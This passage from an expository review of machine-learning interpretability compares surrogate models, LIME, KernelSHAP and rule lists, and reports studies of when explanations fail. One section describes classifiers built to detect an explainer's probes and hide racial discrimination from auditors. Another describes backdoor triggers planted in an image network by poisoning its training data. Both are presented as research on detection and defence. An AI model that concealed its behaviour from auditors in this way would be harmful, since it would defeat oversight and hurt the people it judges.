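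A reader can explain one classification by looking at the filters on the most probable path. The digit tree has eight levels, so the reader looks at eight of its 255 filters. Some filters are easy to interpret. In a smaller tree, a filter that separated 3 from 8 responded to the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The first filter in the Connect 4 tree separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

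Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network. They write that the tree "works in a completely different way", so its filters explain its own decisions but not necessarily the network's.

### A tree that explains the network's own score

The decision tree in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows which filters contributed to the network's score for a category and by how much. Unlike the explanatory graph, it therefore connects parts to an output. The network still does the classifying, since the tree, as Zhang and Zhu point out in their survey, is not designed for it.

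The method starts from a network trained with the extra penalty described earlier, so that each filter in the top convolutional layer tends to respond to one part. The layers after it consist of weighted sums and functions that set negative values to zero. For one particular image, these layers amount to a linear formula:

y ≈ Σ g_d x_d + b

Here y is the score for "bird", x_d is the average activation of filter d (scaled so that filters are comparable), and g_d is the gradient of the score with respect to x_d. The gradients vary between images. For example, the score may depend on head filters when the bird is standing and on wing filters when it is flying.

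The tree sorts these formulas into groups:

1. Make every training image of the category a leaf, with its own formula.
2. Merge two groups whose images have similar formulas, choosing the pair that costs least in the ability to tell the category from other images.
3. Give the merged group the average direction of its gradients, and drop filters that matter little.
4. Repeat until further merging would lose more than it gains in simplicity.

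For a new photograph, the method follows the branches whose formulas best match the photograph's gradient. It can stop near the root for a rough explanation or go further down for a detailed one. A filter's contribution is its weight in the chosen formula times its activation. For example, a bill filter with weight 0.8 and activation 2 contributes 1.6. If two wing filters contribute 0.5 and 0.3, the wing contributes 0.8 in total, half as much as the bill.

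The rough explanations were inaccurate about the contributions of filters. For a VGG-16 network trained on the CUB birds, there were on average five groups just below the root. Zhang and colleagues compared the filter contributions from these groups with those from each image's own gradient, and the score was 0.21, where 1 means identical. A hundred levels down, with about 430 nodes, the score was still only 0.37. AlexNet scored higher, with 0.47 and 0.66. The contributions of whole parts were more accurate. When the researchers removed all the filters for a part and measured the change in the network's output, the estimates near the root were off by about 1% of the average score.

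The part names should be treated with more caution than the numbers. For the CUB birds, the researchers assigned every filter to the nearest of four landmarks (breast, forehead, nape or tail), so a filter that responded to water just behind the bird would have been named after a body part. As with the explanatory graph, the network only had to recognise a single category, so the tree cannot explain an answer such as "gull".

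### LIME

LIME fits a new surrogate for every prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a network too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around one input. To explain why a network called a photograph "gull", LIME proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels.
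2. Make many copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. Describe each copy by a list z′ with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one.
3. Run the network on each copy z and record f(z), its probability for "gull".
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
5. Choose at most K patches with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and fit a linear formula g to them by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))².

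The reader sees the patches with the largest positive coefficients. For text, the method removes words instead of patches. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier. The time an explanation takes depends on how long the classifier takes to run. With 5,000 altered copies, an explanation for a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, and one for the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

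Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Patches cannot express every reason for a classification. For example, if a classifier calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of patches will show this. A linear formula may also fit the classifier badly, even for inputs close to the original, in which case they suggest telling the user how good the fit is.

### Beak, wing and background

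An example shows how a bad fit affects an explanation. A photograph has three patches, the beak, the wing and the background. A network outputs 0.9 for "bird" if the beak and wing are both visible and 0.1 otherwise, regardless of the background.

There are eight ways of showing or hiding three patches. The network outputs 0.9 for two of them and 0.1 for the other six. Among the four versions with a visible beak, the average output is 0.5, and among the four without, it is 0.1. The beak therefore gets a coefficient of 0.4, and so does the wing. With all eight versions weighted equally, the best linear formula is

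−0.1 + 0.4 beak + 0.4 wing + 0 background

Every prediction is off by 0.2, and the squared errors add up to 0.32. The squared distances of the outputs from their average of 0.3 add up to 0.96, so R² is 1 − 0.32/0.96 = 2/3.

The formula correctly shows that the beak and wing matter equally and that the background does not matter. But it also implies that each part contributes to the output on its own. With the wing covered, the formula gives 0.3, while the network outputs 0.1. With both parts covered, the formula gives −0.1, which cannot be a probability.

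LIME's distance weights improve the fit but don't eliminate this problem. If each hidden patch halves a version's weight, the coefficients for the beak and wing rise to 0.53 and R² rises to 0.8. The formula then gives 0.81 for the full photograph, which is closer to 0.9, but it still gives 0.28 with the wing covered.

A decision tree of depth two fits exactly. If the beak is hidden, it outputs 0.1. If the beak is visible, it outputs 0.9 when the wing is also visible and 0.1 when it is not. The tree shows that the network needs both parts, which the linear formula cannot show. But it also wrongly suggests that the beak comes first, when a tree that starts with the wing fits just as well. TREPAN's rules avoid this false order by using a single split, "at least two of: beak visible, wing visible". A soft tree also avoids it, using one filter that adds up the two parts and compares the sum with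 1.5.

Real networks seem to show the same pattern. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares three local surrogates on networks of increasing complexity. The R² of the linear surrogate fell fastest. Ordinary trees also fell behind, because they divide the input space into boxes and the networks' boundaries were curved. Neural decision trees, whose soft splits resemble Frosst and Hinton's, kept a high R² throughout. The inventors of the neural version made this comparison. Although it fits better, a tree of soft splits is harder to read than a short list of weights.

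### KernelSHAP

LIME's formula changes with the width σ, the distance measure and the penalty, all of which the user has to choose. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a choice they could justify from principles. They asked for a linear formula with three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the formula gives exactly the network's output on the original input.
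- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
- *Consistency*: if the network changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever else is visible, its coefficient does not fall.

Only one set of coefficients has all three. They are the Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

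M is the number of patches, S runs over all sets of patches that do not include i, and v(S) is the network's output when only the patches in S are visible. The Shapley value of patch i is the average amount that uncovering it adds to the output, taken over every possible order of uncovering the patches. In the bird example, uncovering the beak adds 0.8 if the wing is already visible and nothing otherwise. The wing is uncovered before the beak in half of the orders, so the beak's Shapley value is 0.4.

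Lundberg and Lee then proved that the weighted regression in LIME produces these values if one drops the penalty and gives each version z′ the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of visible patches and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many. This method is KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite when all the patches are visible or all are hidden, which forces the formula to be exactly right in both cases. With three patches, the other six versions each have a weight of 1/3, and the result is

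0.1 + 0.4 beak + 0.4 wing + 0 background

The constant is 0.1 because that is the network's output with everything hidden.

| Model | All visible | Wing hidden | Beak and wing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear formula, equal weights | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Linear formula, LIME-style weights | 0.81 | 0.28 | −0.26 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tree of depth two | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

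KernelSHAP is right about the original photograph, where the other linear formulas are wrong. But it is the furthest off when the wing is hidden, and its R² over the eight versions is only 1/3. The calculation is correct, but Shapley values are meant to divide the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 among the patches, not to predict the effect of covering one of them.

The weighting matters more when more parts interact. If the network needed the beak, wing and feet together, equal weights would give each a coefficient of 0.2, while the Shapley value of each would be 0.27. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes how different weightings produce different, recognisable sets of coefficients. LIME's weights fall steadily as more patches are hidden, but KernelSHAP's are highest when either very few or nearly all patches are hidden. With ten patches, KernelSHAP gives a version with one visible patch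 the same weight as a version with nine, and 70 times the weight of a version with five. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that the two weightings credit different features when a model is non-linear.

The answer also depends on what "hidden" means. LIME greys a patch out, whereas Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the network's average output over inputs that share the visible features. If a gull is visible and the background is hidden, that average should be mostly over seascapes. This average is hard to compute, so a common shortcut treats the features as independent and fills in any background from the data, including forests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on this choice. *shapr* (2025) describes software that estimates the average without assuming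 independence.

An exact calculation runs the network once for every combination of patches, which means about a million runs for twenty patches and about a billion for thirty. KernelSHAP therefore usually works from a sample. The *shapr* software draws combinations in proportion to their weights and always includes the two extremes. Vidal and Ferry note that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general. This means that, in the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm grows very rapidly with the size of the problem.

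### Optimal trees and rule lists

Most algorithms for growing decision trees are greedy: they choose the best first split, then the best split below it, and never revise earlier choices. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when either the beak or the wing is visible, but not both. Neither patch predicts the answer on its own, so a greedy algorithm gains nothing by splitting on either first, even though a tree that uses both would match the network exactly.

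Finding an optimal tree, the best one of a given size, is also NP-hard. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 760 million trees of depth three that never repeat a feature on a path, and about 5 × 10¹⁸ of depth four. Recent algorithms, such as GOSDT and MurTree, avoid trying them all by storing the solutions to smaller problems and discarding any partial tree that provably cannot beat the best one so far. SPLIT, from 2025, searches exhaustively only near the root and finishes the tree greedily, which is much faster and gives nearly optimal results. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) credits exact algorithms with making trees more useful as global surrogates.

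CORELS does the same for rule lists, which are ordered rules such as "if the feet are webbed, water bird; otherwise, if the legs are long, wader; otherwise, land bird". It finds the best order for a set of rules collected beforehand. It can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but only a few features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. It therefore cannot work from raw pixels, and someone would first have to describe each photograph by patches or named parts.

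Vidal and Ferry point out that all of these algorithms could fit surrogates if trained on the network's outputs instead of the correct labels. They report that optimal trees are often a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. Those comparisons used trees trained on the correct labels, so the gain in fidelity to a deep network could be larger or smaller.

Some methods require the surrogate to match the original model exactly. "Born-again trees", from 2020, turn a random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every input. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate with this perfect agreement "faithful". The method relies on the forest already consisting of trees, and even checking whether one tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard.

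Learning a decision tree from a network's answers alone is hard. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that an algorithm can extract the tree in polynomial time if it can also use the network's internal activations, and if these encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear way. Polynomial time means that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. TREPAN, LIME and KernelSHAP cannot use this method because they treat the network as a black box.

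A simple model can also cover only some of the inputs. A hybrid model uses a rule list where simple rules work well and passes all other inputs to the network. In 2024, Ferry and co-authors built on CORELS to find the best rule list for this purpose, with control over the share of inputs it handles. The rules alone determine the output for those inputs, so they do not have to imitate the network.

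## When does the simple model misdescribe the network?

A surrogate is fitted to the network's responses to a chosen set of inputs. If those inputs are unrealistic, or unlike the ones the network later receives, the surrogate can be wrong about the network even though the fitting went as intended. Most of the evidence for this concerns LIME.

### Artificial inputs and random samples

LIME fits its formula to altered copies of the input, which often look unlike anything in the training data. A bird network's training photographs contain no gull with a grey square for a head, so training did not determine what the network should output for one. When the input is a row of numbers, LIME replaces or alters them at random. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) compared real records of criminal defendants with LIME's altered copies. When both sets were reduced to two dimensions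 and plotted together, the copies lay in clearly different places from the real records.

LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran it 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset to explain a random forest of 500 trees. Each run used 1,000 copies and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

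The cause is the way Lasso, LIME's usual regression method, selects features. It adds them one at a time, each time taking the feature that correlates best with whatever the formula does not yet explain. When two features are nearly tied, the random copies decide which one gets in. Zhou, Hooker and Wang therefore accept a choice only if

c₁ − c₂ > z · √2 · s

where c₁ and c₂ are the correlations of the two leading features, s is the standard error of the difference between them, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The √2 is there because a second run would have random errors of its own. Suppose that with 1,000 copies the correlations differ by 0.01 and s is 0.02. The right-hand side is then 0.047, so s has to shrink by a factor of 4.7. Since s falls with the square root of the number of copies, this takes about 22,000 of them. If the two features matter equally, no number of copies will settle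 their order, so the method needs an upper limit.

More copies require more runs of the network, which *BayLIME* describes as impractical when users need a quick answer. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that adding copies made explanations of text classifiers more stable, with diminishing returns, and that the number needed depended on the dataset. Fitting the formula to real training examples near the input avoids random copies and gives the same explanation every time, but *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that the formula may fit badly where there are few such examples.

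### How the neighbourhood width can cancel a feature

Some errors are the same in every run. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. They studied the version for tabular data, which divides each feature's range into bins, by default four with equal shares of the training data. LIME then represents each copy by whether each feature falls in the same bin as in the original input.

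To make the calculation possible, they assumed that the black box is itself linear, with slope aⱼ for feature j, and that the copies follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A copy x of the original input ξ has the weight exp(−‖x − ξ‖²/2ν²), where ν is the width of the neighbourhood. Their formula for the coefficient is equivalent to

βⱼ = aⱼ · (m_in − m_out)

Here m_in is the weighted average of the feature among copies in the original's bin, and m_out is its average among the others. In this setting, LIME correctly gives a coefficient of 0 to any feature the black box does not use, because aⱼ is then 0. But the coefficient is also 0 whenever m_in equals m_out, however much the feature affects the black box's output.

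This happens when the centre of the weighted copies falls in the middle of the bin. For each feature, the centre is at

(ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²)

so it moves from the original input towards the overall mean as the width increases. Take a feature with slope 10, mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The original value is 0.5, in a bin that runs from 0 to 0.67.

| Width ν | Centre of the weighted copies | LIME's coefficient |
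|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | −2.7 |

All three rows use the same black box, whose output always rises with the feature. But the feature seems irrelevant at a width of 0.7 and seems to lower the output at a width of 0.3.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the cancellation with a black box that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. At a width of 1, the surrogate's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not. They also showed that the surrogate's output at the original input is generally wrong, even though the black box is linear.

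It is less clear how often this affects LIME in practice. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) lets each bin have its own mean and standard deviation. In that setting, the coefficients for a linear black box depend on the number of bins but not on the width. In one example with ten features, using five bins instead of four brought every coefficient close to zero. This can happen when a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the original is in the middle of five bins. That bin runs from −2 to 2, so the feature's average is 0 both inside and outside it.

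The effect of the width also varied in tests on real data. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest that classifies wines and found that raising the width from its default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero. When the width is this small, only copies that match the original in every bin have much weight, so the regression has nothing to compare them with. For linear models of text, however, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that a larger width made little difference. Anyone using LIME on a table can at least repeat the explanation with several widths and numbers of bins, and distrust a feature that appears in only some of the explanations.

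### Classifiers that deceive the explainer

LIME's altered copies of an input differ from real data, so a program can learn to recognise them and treat them differently. Slack and colleagues used this to build classifiers that discriminate against real people but appear fair when examined with LIME or KernelSHAP. Each classifier applies a discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and switches to a harmless one when an input looks like an explainer's altered copy. Geirhos and colleagues' altered networks work on the same principle, responding differently to photographs and to optimised pictures.

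The main test used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had collected them to examine COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Slack and colleagues' biased classifier rated defendants by race alone. The harmless part used one or two decoys, made-up features unrelated to race.

With one decoy feature, LIME ranked the decoy above race for every defendant in the test set. In one explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. The disguised classifier still made the same decisions on real defendants as the openly biased one.

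The attack worked less well on KernelSHAP. One decoy displaced race from first place for 84% of defendants, and two decoys displaced it for 67%. The disguised classifier matched the biased one on only 91% of real defendants. Slack and colleagues attribute the difference to local accuracy, the requirement that the coefficients add up to the network's output. This requirement tends to spread credit over several features, so race still receives some.

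Changing LIME's width did not expose the deception. But classifiers designed to deceive LIME did not deceive KernelSHAP, so using both methods is a partial defence. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another. An auditor can check for bias more directly by using real people instead of artificial inputs, and comparing the classifier's decisions on people with similar records but different races. This would reveal the bias because the disguised classifier still discriminates against real defendants. Discrimination that depends on several features at once would be harder to find this way.

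### New kinds of input

A simplified model that matches a network on familiar inputs may stop matching it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They compressed one part of the network, as researchers often do to interpret it, rather than fitting a separate model to the outputs. They then compared the compressed network with the original.

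In the first task, the network had to predict the type of each closing bracket. The training sentences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. The network's first layer seemed to compute the depth of each position, and its second layer used the depth to find the last bracket still open. The researchers simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the lists of numbers that determine where attention goes. They found the main directions in which these lists vary across 1,000 training sentences and discarded the rest.

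The compressed network, with only four directions left, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed network often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the compressed network would have wrongly expected the original to fail on many new arrangements.

Another simplification, which made attention select only the highest-scoring position, erred in the opposite direction by outperforming the original. On sentences nested more deeply than those in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often. The two matched on everything else.

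Friedman and colleagues think the compression lost finer distinctions but kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even. That is enough to tell an open bracket at depth 3 from one at depth 4, but not from one at depth 5. A feature can be essential to a network's behaviour on unusual inputs and still account for little of the variation on ordinary ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until four were kept.

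The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained networks on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals' predictions more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying one head reduced the share of matching predictions on these words to 75% in Java and 61% in another language. There was no gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the correct bracket.

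All of these networks were small. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might have narrowed some of the gaps, provided the researchers knew which inputs to include. But Eshbaugh found a similar drop with a linear surrogate for a network that predicted Californian house prices. The network had been trained only on the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 for the lowest tenth of incomes.

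### What agreement leaves out

High fidelity can also hide the very thing that makes a network worth using. Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs, and fitted an ordinary linear model directly to the costs. The surrogate agreed closely with the network, with an R² of 0.92. Measured against the true costs, the results were:

| Model | R² on the true costs |
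|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate could hardly have done better than the ordinary linear model, which already has the best linear fit to the costs. Whatever raises the network's score to 0.87 from the linear model's 0.78 must therefore be non-linear, so the surrogate misses it. As in the beak-and-wing example, the network may respond to combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot express. The surrogate shows how the network resembles a simple model, but not why it is more accurate than one. The surrogate's own score of 0.67, well below the linear model's, is more surprising and suggests that it also copied some of the network's errors.

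Fidelity is also of little help in judging when to trust the network. In the housing data, the surrogate agreed with the network about as well for the highest tenth of incomes as for the middle range. But the network's predictions for the highest tenth were so poor that the surrogate's were closer to the true prices.

These results come from small networks and simple surrogates. They are a problem when someone uses a surrogate to learn about the world, such as what drives insurance costs, but not when the question is only what the network outputs.

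### One language model standing in for another

Researchers who study closed language models cannot inspect the models' internals, so they use an open model as a surrogate and assume that the findings carry over, even though the open model was not fitted to the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Surrogate Fidelity* on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

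Their main test, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage. For each question they recorded the log-odds

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

and then removed one sentence at a time. The attribution of a sentence is the amount by which ℓ falls without it. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, ℓ is 2.2. If removing a sentence lowers the probability to 0.6, ℓ falls to 0.4, and the sentence has an attribution of 1.8. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the squared correlation of the log-odds and of the attributions.

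The median was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median for attributions to 0.168. Two models can therefore give the same answers while relying on different parts of the passage.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured agreement. Models that answer correctly have high log-odds when the answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, and this alone produces a strong correlation. Among questions whose answer is yes, the correlation was 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for attributions. Among questions whose answer is no, it was 0.407 for log-odds and 0.429 for attributions. On the questions that both models got right, attributions correlated more strongly than log-odds. The high overall correlation for predictions mostly shows that the models agree on the answers, not that they are equally confident.

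Models with similar internals could also have different attributions. Among the open models, the median agreement on how much attention each sentence receives was 0.904, but one model's attention explained almost none of another's attributions (0.002). Removing a sentence changed the models' internal activations by similar amounts (0.843), but whether the change pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" was much less consistent (0.201). Comparing attention patterns or the size of internal changes would therefore have misleadingly suggested that the models reason alike.

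The study covers only multiple-choice tasks and models whose probabilities are available, so it excludes Claude and GPT-5. Removing a sentence also makes the passage unnatural, much as LIME's grey patches make a photograph unnatural.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, because of such failures, courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read instead of black boxes with explanations attached. The essay is a well-known case against surrogates.

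Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it were always right, it could replace the black box. She adds that if a surrogate agrees with a model on 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody can trust either model. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because one can run both models on the same case and discard the explanation when they disagree. The cases where they agree are a harder problem, since the surrogate may reach the same answer for different reasons.

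In Rudin's example, ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear in these features, and that race is correlated with them. The race coefficient in a linear model could then be compensating for a poor fit to age, even if COMPAS never used race. ProPublica may therefore have inferred a use of race that did not exist, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation concealed a real one.

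The next step is that black boxes are often unnecessary. Rudin claims that when data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team to correct the data, which improved accuracy much more. For the Broward County defendants, the rule-list algorithm CORELS produced three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS:

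1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

In all other cases, the prediction is no arrest. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

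This comparison is strong evidence against COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about deep networks because COMPAS, as Rudin acknowledges, is not a machine learning model. It would also probably be readable if its owner published it. Other results are less favourable to the claim. On Eshbaugh's insurance data, which has meaningful features, the network clearly beat a linear model, though a small decision tree might have matched it. Frosst and Hinton's trees were far less accurate than the networks on measurements of printed letters.

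Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. Limited data usually cannot single out one best model, so many different models are almost equally accurate. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large and varied set probably includes a simple one. Vidal and Ferry likewise recommend choosing among equally accurate models for qualities such as transparency. But a large set may contain only complicated models. For example, thousands of different networks may recognise gulls equally well even if no short list of rules on pixels can.

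For images, Rudin therefore uses a different kind of readable model, a network with an added layer of prototypes. To classify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head and throat, and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. A user can easily follow the sum, but an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, so the user cannot tell whether a head counts as similar because of its shape, its colour or the lighting.

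### Replies to Rudin

The most common reply is that readable models are not accurate enough for many tasks. Zhou, Hooker and Wang write that such models are usually too weak for modern tasks with many kinds of features and very large datasets, though they offer no comparison to support this. Vidal and Ferry take a middle position, writing that explanations made after training are important where a transparent model is infeasible, but can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. For tasks such as writing text, nobody has a readable model that performs nearly as well as a large network.

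Much of this reply is compatible with Rudin's position, which concerns high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. Rudin grants that some such decision might require a black box but had not come across one. Rudin also concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies earn more from secret ones. One proposal in the essay is to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Much of the dispute could then be addressed by comparing accuracy separately for each use.

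Another reply is that a surrogate can be good enough for a narrow question. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether the open model Qwen 2.5-14B could identify the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where Qwen found one sentence that strongly supported its own answer, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question and 29% for guessing. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. A user can tell in advance which group a question belongs to, because the test depends only on Qwen. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would pick the right sentence.

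Rudin makes a similar concession about a network for diagnosing pneumonia. The network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine, not the state of the lungs. Rudin writes that even an explanation of the black box would have revealed this. A surrogate can be much less faithful to the network when it is used to notice reliance on a printed word than when it is used to justify a prison sentence.

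A third reply is to report fidelity separately for different kinds of input, because a single average can hide a group for which the surrogate fails. Suppose a surrogate for a network that assesses loan applicants agrees with it on 891 of 900 employees but only 60 of 100 self-employed people. Its overall fidelity is 95%, but its explanations are of little use to the self-employed. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for any single model fitted to a mixed population. The largest group dominates the fit, and a trend in the whole population can run in the opposite direction within each group.

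A surrogate tree makes it easy to report fidelity by group, because each leaf is already a group of inputs with its own fidelity, which TREPAN uses to decide where to split. For other surrogates, researchers have to choose the groups. Eshbaugh's figures for low and middle incomes are useful because income turned out to matter, but grouping by house age might have shown nothing. Each group also needs enough data, which is hardest to obtain for the unusual inputs on which Friedman and colleagues' simplified models failed.

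## Which family helps people find faults and predict the network?

A picture of a unit makes no predictions, so comparing all three families requires a task that any kind of explanation might help with. Researchers commonly ask people either to find a known fault, usually one the researchers planted, or to predict what the network will do with new inputs.

No study seems to have tested all three families on the same task. Separate studies offer limited evidence that surrogates can help people recognise a visible shortcut and predict decisions about tabular data, that synthesised pictures can reveal a trigger that no available image contains, and that concept graphs can help correct a known fault.

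### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues, the inventors of LIME, ran the best-known test of fault-finding. They deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier applied a simple formula to features from Inception, a deep network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

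The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and what they thought it relied on. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
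| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of it may come from looking at the two mistakes a second time. Snow is also an easy case for LIME, because it fills whole patches of the photograph and is easy to recognise.

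Another experiment used two text classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. One correctly classified 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of websites on the same subjects, because it had learned cues such as authors' names. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many of these cues, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Someone who looked only at the scores on held-out posts would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online, who compared explanations of both classifiers, were good at choosing the better one.

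Other recruits then improved the worse classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant in its explanations, in three rounds that took about 11 minutes in total. These classifiers were not deep networks, but the result is useful evidence because the recruits knew nothing about machine learning and never saw the websites used to measure the improvement.

### Triggers planted in an image classifier

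LIME can only highlight features present in the input. If a smiley face causes a network to make errors, but no available photograph contains one, LIME will not reveal the problem. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether synthesised pictures can reveal such problems.

Twelve triggers were planted in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet with a small share of the photographs altered or relabelled. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the image as a bullfrog. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network classify the photograph as a cicada. The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31 to 43%.

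The researchers compared nine methods. Some made pictures of units by activation maximisation, while others searched for a patch that would change the network's answer when pasted onto a photograph. For each method, 100 people looked at the results and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%.

No single method had an average above 50%. The 2017 Fourier recipe of Olah and his co-authors was among the worst. Another version of activation maximisation, which generates the image with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, was among the best, although both pictured the same output unit. Patch-based methods also did well. Showing people all nine methods' results together gave the highest score, but the lead was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers.

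The results for inner units are discouraging for component visualisation. Casper and colleagues made pictures of the ten units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the wrong class, but these helped less than pictures of the class's output unit. The researchers suggest that a trigger usually acts through a combination of units, and that pictures of single units also show many features unrelated to the trigger.

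A real audit would be harder because here the faulty class, one of 1,000, was already identified, the participants had only eight options to choose from, and planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong effect. But the methods did not need any image containing the trigger. The researchers also tested 16 heat-map methods on images that did contain a trigger patch, and most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating it.

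### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The students in the husky experiment could see the snow, and Casper's participants had the right answer in front of them, but real users often don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

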